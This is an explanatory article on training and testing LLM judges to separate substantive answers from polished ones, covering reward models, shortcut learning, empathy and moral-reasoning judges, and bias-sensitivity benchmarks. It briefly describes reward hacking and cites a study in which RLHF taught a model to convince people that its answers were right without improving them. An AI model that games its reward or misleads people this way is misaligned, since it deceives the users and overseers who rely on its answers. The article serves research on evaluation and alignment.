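# Training LLM judges to tell substantive answers from superficially persuasive ones

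## How LLM judges work and why polish can pass for substance

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades text, usually the answers of other language models. It scores an answer or picks the better of two. Developers once relied on human readers for this work but now leave much of it to judges, both when they test a finished model and when they train a new one. Judges are cheap and fast, but they are known to sometimes prefer a well-presented answer over a better one.

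Suppose someone asks whether water boils at a higher or lower temperature on a mountain than at sea level. One model replies that it boils at a lower temperature, by roughly 1 °C for every 300 metres, because the air pressure is lower. Another praises the question, confidently says the boiling point rises, lists three bulleted reasons under a bold heading and ends with a friendly offer of tips for cooking at altitude. The second answer is wrong, but it is longer, warmer, tidier and more confident. A strong judge would probably still choose the first, since the fact is in any school textbook. When a question is near the limit of what the judge can check, polish can influence the verdict more.

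The first answer has more substance, while the second has more surface cues. Substance is the correctness, relevance, sound reasoning and usable help that make an answer good for the task. Surface cues are features that can change while the substance stays the same, such as length, layout, jargon, confidence, citations, flattery or emotional tone.

### What judges do and how they give a verdict

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) describes two jobs for an LLM judge. As an evaluator, the judge compares two models' answers to the same questions, and the developer combines its verdicts into a win rate. As a source of reward, it scores the answers of a model in training, and the training pushes that model towards answers that score well. The judge's mistakes make the ranking of models misleading when it evaluates, and shape the new model's behaviour when it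 supplies the reward.

Judges also differ in their output. A reward model outputs a single number. To build one, developers take an ordinary language model and add a small layer that turns its internal representation of the text into a score. The score comes with no explanation, so nobody can tell whether it came from the facts or the bullet points. Other judges give their verdict as text, and those that write out an assessment first are called reasoning judges. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls judges that output a number "discriminative" and those that output text "generative".

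Either kind can work pointwise, scoring one answer at a time, or pairwise, comparing two. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has sample prompts for both. In the pointwise prompt, the judge analyzes the answer step by step and then scores it from 1 to 10 for "helpfulness, accuracy, and clarity". In the pairwise prompt, the judge chooses the better of two answers, with depth of explanation among the criteria. Clarity and depth are reasonable criteria but easy to imitate, since three bulleted reasons look like depth even if none of them is true. A third format supplies a reference answer for comparison, which helps most on factual questions where the judge's own knowledge is unreliable.

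Pointwise and pairwise judging each have weaknesses. Pointwise scores lack a point of comparison, so they can miss small differences, and one judge's 7 may be another's 5. Pairwise verdicts catch small differences but can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. They can also magnify differences that don't matter. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave four open models pairs of answers that followed formatting instructions equally well and differed only in a feature such as assertiveness. The pairwise prompt allowed ties, but the judges chose one in only 2% to 7% of cases. When the same judges scored the answers separately, they gave both the same mark in 85% to 93% of cases. This may be partly because a seven-point scale is coarse, and will also give equal marks to answers that differ slightly in substance. The models tested are now old,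 so the gap between the formats may have changed.

### How a judge learns from preferences

A reward model learns from preference data, in which each question has two answers and a label showing which one a person (or another model) chose. It learns from these comparisons but scores answers one at a time. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for predicting the winner of a contest between two items, connects the scores to the comparisons.

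Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, derives it in a few lines. Give each answer a positive strength *p*, and let the chance that answer 1 wins be its share of the total, *p*₁ / (*p*₁ + *p*₂). A neural network produces numbers of any size, including negative ones, so write each strength as an exponential, *p* = e^*r*, where *r* is the score. Dividing top and bottom by e^*r*₁ then gives

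P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)) = σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂)

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores mean a 50% chance. A lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Only the gap matters: adding ten to every score changes no prediction, so a score from a reward model means nothing by itself.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible, by minimising a loss of −log σ(*r*_chosen − *r*_rejected) averaged over all pairs. If the chosen answer leads by two points, the loss is about 0.13. If it trails by two points, the loss is about 2.13, and the pair changes the model much more. The loss does not depend on why the annotator preferred an answer, so the model can use any feature that helps it score chosen answers above rejected ones. In *Robust Reward Modeling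 via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) attribute the weakness of reward models to this standard objective, which does not require the model to separate the causes of quality from features that merely accompany them.

The adjusting is done by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples picked for a purpose. A pretrained language model has learned to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text. To turn it into an assistant, developers take questions with good answers and adjust the model's weights until it assigns those answers a higher probability. These adjustments are 10 to 100 times smaller than in pretraining, according to Lambert in *Lecture 2* of a course based on the textbook. A reward model is trained the same way, except that the Bradley-Terry loss replaces next-word prediction. Practitioners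 usually go through the preference data only once, because a second pass tends to make the model memorise it. A reasoning judge can start in a similar way, by imitating assessments that a stronger model wrote.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of imitating good ones. Something scores each answer, and an algorithm changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scorer is a reward model, and the aim is to maximise the average score minus a penalty for straying too far from the model's starting point. The penalty is there because the score only approximates what people want. If bulleted lists raise the score, the model will learn to write more lists, whether or not they are useful. Raising the score without getting better at the task is called reward hacking. Reinforcement learning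 can also train the judge. Zhou and colleagues have a reasoning judge write an assessment and a verdict, then give it a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the known label and 0 if it doesn't.

### Bias and error

A judge might give the wrong verdict on the boiling-water question because it favors the confident, friendly answer, even though it has the physics right. It might also have the physics wrong, in which case the tone may not have affected the verdict.

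Zhou and colleagues put the distinction formally. A judge *J* receives an instruction *I*, a set of answers *R* and a context *C*, which covers everything else in front of it, such as a remark placed between the answers. Let *Q* stand for how well an answer does the task. Ideally the verdict depends on that alone:

*J*(*I*, *R*, *C*) = *f*(*Q*)

Real judges may also respond to *Z*, the features of an answer that have no bearing on the task, and to the context:

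*J*(*I*, *R*, *C*) = *f*(*Q*, *Z*, *C*)

Bias is a systematic change in the verdict when *Z* or *C* changes and *Q* stays fixed. An example of *Z* is the word "undoubtedly" in front of a false claim that 0.11 is greater than 0.9. An example of *C* is a note that 90% of people prefer the second answer. Error is a failure to estimate *Q* because the judge lacks knowledge or reasoning ability. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a judge accepts 7 as the square root of 36. The wrong answer in that pair is presented no more persuasively than the right one, and the judge misses the mistake. Earlier benchmarks had classified such cases as bias.

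To test whether a judge preferred a false answer because of its style or because the judge has the physics wrong, we can swap the presentation, writing the true answer about boiling water in the warm, bulleted style and the false one in a single flat sentence. If the judge now picks the true answer, it was swayed by style. If it still picks the false one, it has the physics wrong.

The main way to reduce a judge's bias is to train it on matched pairs of answers to the same question, which differ in one chosen respect and as little as possible in others. Such pairs can teach a judge to give no credit for a bold heading, but they can't be expected to teach it the physics it needs to assess a physics answer. Zhou and colleagues' results fit this. They trained one reasoning judge and two reward models with examples of this general sort, and compared each with a version that had not seen them.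 Accuracy rose by 16 to 24 percentage points on pairs with a planted surface cue, but changed little on untouched pairs: from 71.7% to 72.1% for the reasoning judge, and from 77.0% to 75.5% and 79.8% to 77.2% for the reward models. After training, the judges still got roughly a quarter of the untouched pairs wrong, though people will disagree about some of those too.

The distinction is less clear in practice, because a judge that can't tell which answer is right has little to go on except presentation. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, larger generative judges were less easily swayed than smaller ones, as one would expect if some bias comes from gaps in knowledge.

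### Why ordinary preference data teach shortcuts

A shortcut is a surface cue that a judge has learned to use in place of substance because the two went together in its training data. The idea comes from image recognition, where a classifier may identify an animal by its usual background. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) applies it to reward models, using flattery as an example. If most of the chosen answers in the training data agree with the user, the reward model can learn to reward agreement. Its good performance on similar new data hides the problem, but it fails when the better answer disagrees with the user. *DynaCF* (2026) lists other possible shortcuts from earlier research, including length, formatting, markers of confidence and template-like phrases.

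Substance and polish go together partly because a model or person able to get the answer right is often able to explain it well. Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models, gives the example of reasoning questions, where writing out the steps may make an answer both longer and better. Lambert's lecture illustrates a preference pair with two explanations of why the sky is blue. The chosen one describes how the atmosphere scatters short wavelengths more than long ones, while the rejected one trails off into "it's basically just physics". The chosen answer is more informative and also sounds more competent, so a model could rank this pair correctly whether it had learned to reward information or an assured tone.

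The second reason is that the people who label the data may like polish for its own sake. In Chatbot Arena's *Sentiment Control* analysis, answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time. *Sentiment Control* acknowledges that this figure can't separate the two reasons, because the cheerful answers may also have been better. The same doubt applies to Bharadwaj and colleagues' findings from 2,500 examples in a collection used to train many reward models. When only one of two answers used list-like structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time.

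Either way, the cue predicts the label, which gives a judge reason to rely on it. Suppose a judge's own reading of the substance picks the better answer 75% of the time, and the better answer also has the tidier layout 65% of the time, independently. When the two signals disagree, the judge should still go with substance, but its confidence should fall from 75% to about 62%. On a harder question, where its reading of the substance is right only 55% of the time, it should choose the tidier answer, which will be the better one in about 60% of such conflicts. As long as the correlation holds, a judge that uses layout this way has a lower loss than one that ignores it. Training therefore favours using layout, and layout affects the verdict most when the judge is least able to assess the substance.

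Shortcuts can favour polish or count against it. *UNMASK* (2026) presents a method for finding such cues in text data and covers RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models. In the benchmark's mathematics questions, a teacherly opening phrase helped predict which answer was labelled better. In another part, length and formatting were signs of the worse answer. A judge could learn either pattern, and may score higher for it on a test set that contains the same pattern.

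More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, because it contains the same correlation between surface features and quality. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) prove in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* that, for a simplified, linear model, training will generally leave some weight on surface features however many pairs it uses, even when every label reflects true quality. Real judges are not linear models, so the proof is suggestive at best, but the team's experiment on a small neural network points the same way. According to their summary, *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, they tested the network on pairs that reversed the usual correlation, so that the better option had the worse surface features. The network chose correctly about 25% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance, with both 2,000 and 128,000 training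 pairs.

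## Deciding what counts as substance, and who is to say

A judge trained on matched pairs learns whatever distinction the labels mark, so a developer first has to write down what makes an answer good for the task. In mathematics this is fairly easy, because the result is right or wrong and each step follows or doesn't. A cheerful tone changes neither, so the judge should treat tone as a surface cue and ignore it.

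That rule doesn't apply to every task. A curt reply to a grieving person is worse for being curt, even if everything in it is true. People seldom take moral advice from someone who scolds them. Persuasive writing is partly meant to appeal to emotion. But tone can also take the place of help. A reply can be full of sympathy and offer nothing else, and moral advice can use phrases like "competing obligations" without ever weighing one obligation against another.

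### Separating warmth from help

Suppose someone writes to a chatbot late at night. Their mother had a stroke on Friday, they have a shift in the morning, their brother isn't answering his phone, and they feel they are letting everyone down. One reply reads: "I'm so sorry you're going through this. Your feelings are completely valid, and it takes real courage to share them. You are stronger than you know, and you are never alone. Be gentle with yourself and take things one day at a time."

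Another reads, "That's a lot to deal with since Friday, and with your brother not picking up, it has all landed on you. Being stretched this thin isn't the same as letting people down. The shift is the most urgent thing. Do you want help writing to your manager tonight, or would you rather talk about your mum first?"

Both are kind, but the first would fit under almost any sad message. Criteria along these lines would separate them:

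1. The reply picks up the particulars of the message and gets them right. A quick check is whether someone could paste it unchanged under a different person's message.
2. It acknowledges the feeling and doesn't play it down.
3. It gives the person something to use, such as a fact, a question worth answering or an offer of specific help.
4. It doesn't treat a guess as settled, for instance by agreeing that the brother is selfish.

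Warmth earns credit under the second criterion. It never lowers a reply's marks, but it can't make up for failing the first or third criterion. The sympathetic reply therefore passes two criteria and fails two, while the attentive reply passes all four. Small edits to the attentive reply can test whether the criteria work as intended. Adding a sentence of sympathy should leave its marks unchanged. Removing all the warmth should lower its mark on the second criterion, but it should still beat the sympathetic reply. A judge that prefers this cold version to the warm one has over-corrected by learning to mark answers down for a surface cue.

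The third criterion depends on what the person wants. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) counts unsolicited advice as a fault, along with dismissing the other person's feelings and turning the conversation to oneself. If the writer had said they only wanted to talk, the offer to draft a message would be a small mistake, and the question about their mother would be the useful part.

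Some evidence also weighs against treating warmth as a warning sign. Earlier research found that models fine-tuned to be warm became less accurate. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, repeated this fine-tuning and added control models trained on the same conversations in their original tone. The control models lost about as much accuracy as the warm ones, or more. On school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 39% to 25% after the control training but scored 41% after the warm training. Warmth can still reduce accuracy when a question doesn't call for it. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every answer, its score on trivia questions fell from 73% to 62%.

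### How well judges assess empathy

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed comparison with experts. Three experts, a larger group of crowdworkers and three LLMs rated 200 text conversations in which one person describes a personal problem and another offers support. They used 21 questions from four existing or new rating schemes. The team measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It is 0 when two raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly.

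The median agreement was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between the experts' median rating and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowdworkers. Gemini's figure is slightly inflated because the median of three experts' ratings varies less than any one expert's rating. Still, Gemini tended to be reliable on the same questions as the experts, unlike the crowdworkers.

The judge and the experts agreed most on behaviour that is directly visible in the text. Their kappa was 0.86 on whether the supporter encouraged the other person to say more, and 0.74 on practical advice. It was lowest, at 0.17, on whether the supporter dismissed the other person's emotions, where pairs of experts reached 0.35 to 0.51. The judge also did poorly on whether replies were relevant (0.23) and on a single broad question about empathy (0.35). Kappa is unstable for behaviour that seldom occurs, so the exact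 figure for dismissal may not mean much. The weakness is still a problem, because a supporter can dismiss someone in very kind words. In one conversation, the experts marked "Yea, we all wish things were different" as dismissive because it treated one person's trouble as everybody's.

One of the four schemes has separate questions on whether a reply would make someone feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen. Kumar and colleagues found that eight of its nine ratings overlapped heavily. A developer who adds them up would count much the same impression several times, so a warm but hollow reply could get most of the points.

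In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) divide support into soothing (comforting the person), reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsing (agreeing with the person's account of who or what is to blame). This division does more to expose hollow replies. They had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or seeking advice, once with no special instruction, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Both roles made the replies more soothing, but the friend endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist did the opposite. A judge that scored only comfort would have missed this difference.

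Two counsellors in training or practice, recruited through a university's professional counselling programme, then rated 60 of the replies. The table gives weighted kappa for each kind of behaviour.

| Raters compared | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two experts | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Experts' average and Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Experts' average and Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
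| Experts' average and lay raters' average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

Chi and colleagues point out that averaging is again the reason the judges seem to outdo the experts on endorsement. The experts' own figure of 0.40 may be more useful. Endorsement is hard to judge because it is sometimes right. For example, a person who has been treated badly may need to hear it.

These studies compared judges' marks with people's. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *EMPA*, tested more directly whether hollow sympathy fools judges. They took 98 supportive replies and replaced each with an emotional platitude, a motivational slogan or psychological jargon, keeping the rest of the conversation the same. A judge that marked separate criteria, each with evidence from the text, lowered its score in 86% of cases. According to the results table, a judge without criteria lowered its score in only 26% of cases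 and on average scored the hollow replies higher than the originals. The paper's text attributes these last figures to a different scorer, one that measures only the strength of a reply, so it is unclear how badly the judge without criteria did, but the 86% figure is not affected.

Judges can err in the other direction, rewarding solutions where people wanted comfort. *EmplifAI* (2026) covers Japanese conversations between patients and a supporter played by a language model. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave full marks to replies that were polite, positive and constructive. Human raters, who were looking for emotional validation, disagreed.

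No published experiment seems to have trained a judge on matched pairs of hollow and useful support. The nearest is again by Shi and colleagues, who trained small models to score empathy and gave one version extra training on rewrites of the same reply, ranked from more to less empathetic. Agreement with people on which of two replies was more empathetic went from 77.7% to 78.0%, which is no real change. The rewrites also differed in how much empathy they showed, not in whether the support was hollow or useful. *Empathy-R1* (2025) describes a reward model trained on a similar contrast, between empathetic and non-empathetic answers. Another empathy reward model, in *Echo-N1* (2025), agreed with its annotators' preferences 93% of the time on familiar kinds of dialogue but only 69% when a different model had written the replies. A judge trained on matched pairs for empathy would also need to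 stay accurate on replies from a different model.

### Whether judges of moral reasoning capture the reasoning

Superficially persuasive moral advice often uses the language of careful deliberation. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is the capacity to produce them for appropriate reasons. A model can have the first without the second. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), 13 models nearly always wrote in the style of the highest stages of a psychological scale of moral development, regardless of their size or the prompt. Some gave justifications that didn't fit the actions they chose. The paper attributes this to alignment training but acknowledges that the evidence is only correlational.

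In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and Machidon (2026) collected judgments and reasons from people and models on 500 moral questions. The models often reached the same verdict as most of the human annotators but gave systematically different reasons for it. Comparing verdicts would not reveal this difference, and both sets of reasons would get equal credit under a training label that records only the verdict.

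*MoReBench* (2025) is the largest attempt to grade the reasoning itself. Experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. Each criterion is one thing that good reasoning about the dilemma should include or avoid, weighted from −3 to +3, and an LLM judge decides whether an answer meets it. When two experts made these decisions on a sample, their agreement had a kappa of 0.75. The best LLM judge, GPT-5, had an F1 score of 77.5% against the experts' decisions in its worst category. F1 balances missed criteria against false alarms. GPT-oss-120b, an open-weight model, reached 76.3% at about an eightieth of the cost.

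The benchmark's makers also had experts write poor, middling and good reasoning for 30 dilemmas, and the judge's scores separated the three levels. Good arguments for opposite conclusions scored 0.53 and 0.55, a difference small enough to be due to chance. So a judge with detailed criteria can reward sound reasoning on either side of a dilemma. A harder test would set poor reasoning in impressive language against good reasoning in plain words.

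Long answers have more chances to meet a criterion, so *MoReBench* includes an alternative score that adjusts for length. It multiplies a model's average score by 1,000 and divides by the average length of its answers in characters. A model that averages 2,000 characters has its score halved, whether the extra text is padding or careful argument. This is a defensible way to compare models, but using it as a training label would penalize length itself.

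The criteria also have weaknesses. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, found that 44% of the experts' rubrics broke the benchmark's rule about generality. Rewriting them to follow the rule raised models' scores by 18.4 points on average, with the same judge and answers. A large part of the models' apparent failure therefore came from how the experts had worded the rubrics.

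Zhu and Lazar also asked models to write their own lists of criteria. Claude Opus 4.6's lists covered 89% of what the experts had listed, while its ordinary answers scored 71%. For Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, the figures were 81% and 54%. They conclude that models know more about morality than their answers show. But the result also counts against using checklists to measure judgment, because if a model that small can name four-fifths of the relevant considerations, naming them is only weak evidence that an answer has weighed them well. Zhu and Lazar themselves treat listing considerations and organising them into an argument as separate abilities.

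Two other designs try to test the reasoning more directly. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) asks the model a fixed set of critical questions and scores how well it defends itself, regardless of its verdict. This should be harder to pass on vocabulary alone. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) points out that most test dilemmas leave out irrelevant details, so the model doesn't have to do the hardest part of moral reasoning. Matched pairs could restore those details, so that the better answer is the one that identifies what matters. None of these studies has trained a judge that way.

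### Judging an argument apart from its conclusion

A judge of persuasive writing has to score how well the writer argues, even when it would reject the conclusion. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* that judges can't reliably do this. They collected 27,756 arguments for and against the same claims, which included matters of opinion, misinformation and harmful statements. A second set has 2,947 pairs of bare assertions that differ only in the group they mention.

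In one example, a judge gave the sentence "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a persuasiveness score of 1 out of 7. When "can" was changed to "cannot", the score rose to 6, and the judge praised the sentence for its reliance on evidence, though it contains none. Human raters gave both versions a 1. All 15 models the team tested showed the bias, with average gaps of up to 3.4 points, and a bare assertion that fitted a model's training could score higher than a well-made argument for the other side.

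Zahraei and colleagues tried four prompts, including one that told the judge to rate the rhetoric whether or not it agreed. None removed the bias on harmful claims or misinformation, and explicit instructions to set agreement aside made it worse in 35% to 43% of conditions. In 88% of the failures that the team analysed, the judge wrote that the argument offered no support and then gave it a high score anyway, often because the claim was generally accepted.

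True claims might be rated as more persuasive because they really are, so the team tested the effect of belief using an invented person, Dr. Soriel Anvik. They fine-tuned a model on about a thousand documents praising him. This raised the model's persuasiveness rating for "Soriel Anvik is honest" from 1 to 6 and lowered its ratings for some strong arguments against him from 7 to 1. Training on critical documents had the reverse effect. Because Anvik is invented, the model can't have become better informed about him, so the experiment shows that belief can cause the bias. It doesn't show how strong the effect is in ordinary models, since the training was unusually heavy, with 40 passes through the favourable documents and 500 through the critical ones.

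The same bias appeared when judges marked essays and debates. It also grew during preference training. In one family of models, the gap on misinformation rose from 2.4 to 3.3 points after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Most of the models tested are small or old, though DeepSeek v3.2 had one of the larger gaps.

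Whether a conclusion is true counts as substance in fact-checking but is a distraction in judging rhetoric. If a developer uses a judge that favours true conclusions to label essays for their rhetoric, the labels will partly reflect what each essay concludes. One remedy is to build training pairs in which each conclusion appears equally often with the better and the worse argument, so that the judge isn't rewarded for favouring one side.

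It isn't obvious what "more persuasive" should mean. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people asked to choose the more persuasive of two arguments agreed with each other only 56% of the time. A developer could use real changes of mind as the label instead, but current judges predict those poorly. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found only slight agreement between models' judgments and whether an argument had persuaded someone. The models gave too much weight to signals of credibility and too little to novelty and emotional engagement.

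### Where the labels should come from

When a question has a checkable answer, that answer is the best source of labels, because it doesn't depend on how persuasive a response sounds. Checkable answers can also help in studies of tone. For part of their empathy test, Shi and colleagues gave a model the correct answer to a factual question and had it write one empathetic and one unempathetic reply. Both replies should be equally correct, so any difference in the ratings should come from the tone. But a correct final answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, and most requests for support or advice have no correct answer to check.

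Experts are the natural choice for those, but they disagree for reasons that more training may not remove. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate 360 model-written replies about mental health. Some were consistently stricter than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale, and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Each had a coherent view of how cautious or directive a reply should be, so averaging their scores may produce a label that none of them would defend. The clinicians in *SAFE-Teen* (2026) also struggled to agree on the right approach to safety, even after two sessions meant to align their ratings.

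Ordinary raters are cheaper and often stand in for the people who will use the model, but polished writing sways them too. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo showed in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) that annotators noticed fewer factual errors in assertive answers. Wen and colleagues found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that training on human feedback made a model better at convincing people that its answers were right, but no better at the task.

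Newer studies of emotional support find much the same. The lay raters in Chi and colleagues' study noticed only 18 of the 30 cases of endorsement that both experts had marked. They rated the friend and the therapist about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4), although the two roles differed in how far they backed the user's version of events. Kumar and colleagues' crowdworkers gave higher marks than the experts on 18 of 21 questions. In nearly half of the conversations that the experts considered dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) reports that raters found replies from three older models more empathic than replies from people with a background in psychology (about 4.2 versus 3.7), though the well-liked replies tended to follow a template.

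The experts may not always be right. When people seeking support rated the replies themselves, crowdworkers agreed with them more than experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the support seekers and crowdworkers were both being polite, but the experts may also have been wrong about what made people feel understood. A person's own answer should count for a lot in judging whether a reply comforts them, though they may be badly placed to judge whether it left them with a mistaken idea about their brother.

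A stronger model can label thousands of pairs cheaply and consistently. On endorsement, the two judges in Chi and colleagues' study agreed with each other at 0.75, far more than the two experts did. But consistent labels can still be wrong, because models trained on similar data may share blind spots. A judge trained on their labels will inherit those blind spots, including the preference for agreeable conclusions that Zahraei and colleagues found. Developers can audit the labels automatically, but they usually use another model to do it.

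The best source of judgments may differ between criteria, even within a single pair. For the message about the stroke, a model can probably be trusted to report whether a reply asks a question or mentions the shift. An expert can better judge whether the reply encourages a harmful reading of the brother's silence. When experts disagree on principle about which reply is better, leaving the pair out is safer than labelling it a draw, because a draw would train the judge to ignore the difference.

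## Measuring how far a judge is swayed

Once developers have labels they trust, they can test a judge before training it. Otherwise they can't tell whether training helped, and they may train against a fault the judge never had. The usual method is to add a surface cue to one answer in a pair and count how often the verdict changes, though a careless count can make a poor judge look good.

### Counting changed verdicts

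Suppose a developer has 200 pairs of answers and knows which answer in each pair is better. The judge picks the better answer in 150 of them. The developer then rewrites the weaker answers in a warmer tone, without improving them, and asks the judge again. If it now gets 30 of those 150 pairs wrong, its bias sensitivity rate for warmth is 30/150, or 20%:

bias sensitivity rate = (right verdicts that become wrong) / (all verdicts that were right at first)

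The other 50 pairs don't count, because the judge got them wrong before the developer added any warmth.

Zhou and colleagues introduced this measure with JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark of 12 cues. They began with 500 human-labelled pairs per cue. For style cues, a language model removed the cue from the better answer and added it to the weaker one, changing as little else as possible. In other tests, they kept the answers' wording and either swapped their order or added a note that most people preferred the weaker one. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged the rewritten pairs afresh, and the team dropped any pair on which it disagreed with the human label.

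The table gives bias sensitivity rates, in percent, for nine of the 18 judges tested. "Flattery" includes agreeing with a user who is wrong.

| Judge | Kind | Emotional tone | Assertiveness | Flattery | All cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | general model | 5.5 | 5.9 | 8.1 | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | general model | 6.7 | 11.6 | 9.2 | 11.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | general model | 12.3 | 23.3 | 27.6 | 26.9 |
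| GPT-3.5 Turbo | general model | 22.3 | 35.3 | 39.7 | 35.2 |
| Selene 1 Mini | fine-tuned for judging | 20.6 | 43.8 | 30.0 | 23.9 |
| JudgeLM-7B | fine-tuned for judging | 23.9 | 26.3 | 38.8 | 31.6 |
| Auto-J-13B | fine-tuned for judging | 32.7 | 45.5 | 50.3 | 38.5 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | fine-tuned for judging | 51.4 | 68.4 | 45.4 | 42.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | reward model | 6.5 | 7.0 | 10.5 | 11.4 |

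The reward model's overall figure covers only nine cues, because the other three involve seeing both answers together.

All four judges fine-tuned for judging did much worse than the best general models, and three of them did worse than Qwen2.5-7B. Zhou and colleagues suspect that such fine-tuning encourages judges to rely on superficial patterns. The evidence for this is weak, because the best general models are much larger than the fine-tuned judges. In the only like-for-like comparison, the fine-tuned judge Selene did better than the ordinary instruction-following version of Llama-3.1-8B, the model it is built on, with an overall rate of 23.9% against 31.6%.

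The rates for strong judges are probably too low, because the team discarded any pair whose rewrite also fooled Gemini. This removed some of the cues most likely to fool a strong judge. Zhou and colleagues also found that some reward models with high accuracy on the unaltered pairs still had rates of 23% to 27%.

### Chance and the placing of the cue

Judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the prompt stays the same. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, sent a set of everyday questions twice to five language models released in 2026, and the second verdict differed from the first in about 2% to 9% of cases. They therefore measure the excess, which is the share of verdicts that change when the cue is added minus the share that change when the same prompt is sent again.

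In the example above, suppose sending the original 150 pairs again would have flipped 12 verdicts. The same correction then leaves only 18 of the 30 flips attributable to the cue, and the rate falls from 20% to 12%. The corrected rate slightly understates the cue's effect, because a chance flip can undo a flip that the cue caused. It doesn't overstate the effect, provided chance flips are equally common with and without the cue.

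The effect of a cue on accuracy also depends on which answer carries it. A judge that penalizes citations will do better when the weaker answer has one and worse when the better answer does. Lukassen and colleagues saw this with typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict without writing any text. Adding an invented citation to the weaker answer raised a typical model's accuracy from 66% to 81%, while adding it to the better answer lowered accuracy to 41%. If they had added it only to the weaker answer, the models would have seemed to get better at judging, when they were actually reacting to the citation. Penalizing an invented source may be sensible, so a test with real citations would be needed to show whether this is a fault.

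JudgeBiasBench and the confidence test in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) put style cues only on the weaker answer. In the confidence test, wrong answers sound certain and right ones are hedged. Such tests can detect a judge that favors confident answers, but a judge that penalizes them would pass easily. To detect this over-correction, a test must also put the cue on the better answer.

Counting verdicts also misses smaller effects. On 19% to 24% of prompts, emotional tone, citations, claimed majorities and changes of order moved the typical typed decision model's probability by more than 0.10 without changing its verdict. The verdict flipped about as often. A developer who only wants to know which answer won can ignore these shifts, but they matter if the score is used as a training reward.

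Most cues mainly affected close calls. Verdicts that a model had given a probability below 0.6 flipped 30% of the time, compared with 3% for those above 0.9. But emotional tone and citations on the better answer flipped even confident verdicts.

### Comparing a judge with people

These counts require knowing which answer is better. When that isn't known, a developer can compare the judge with human votes. Bharadwaj and colleagues measure skew, the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with more of the cue, and miscalibration, the share in which its choice differs from that of the human majority.

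A judge can have the same skew as people and still disagree with them often. Suppose the judge and the human majority each prefer the flattering version in 50 of 100 pairs. Their skew is the same, but they may have preferred the flattering version in different pairs, and in the worst case they disagree on all 100.

The team tested five cues (length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness), with 100 questions for each. A language model rewrote an answer to add the cue, then rewrote the result to remove it. The judges compared these two rewrites, so that any traces left by the rewriting would be in both. Three people also voted on each pair.

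On average, four reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, compared with 50% for random choice. They did worst on jargon and vagueness, where they disagreed more than half the time. They chose the version with a list in 89.5% of cases, but people chose it about as often, and the disagreement rate was only about 15%. A strong preference isn't a fault if people share it. The models favoured the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did, but still disagreed with them on 40.6% of those pairs.

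The team also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. The models chose the sycophantic answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it about half the time.

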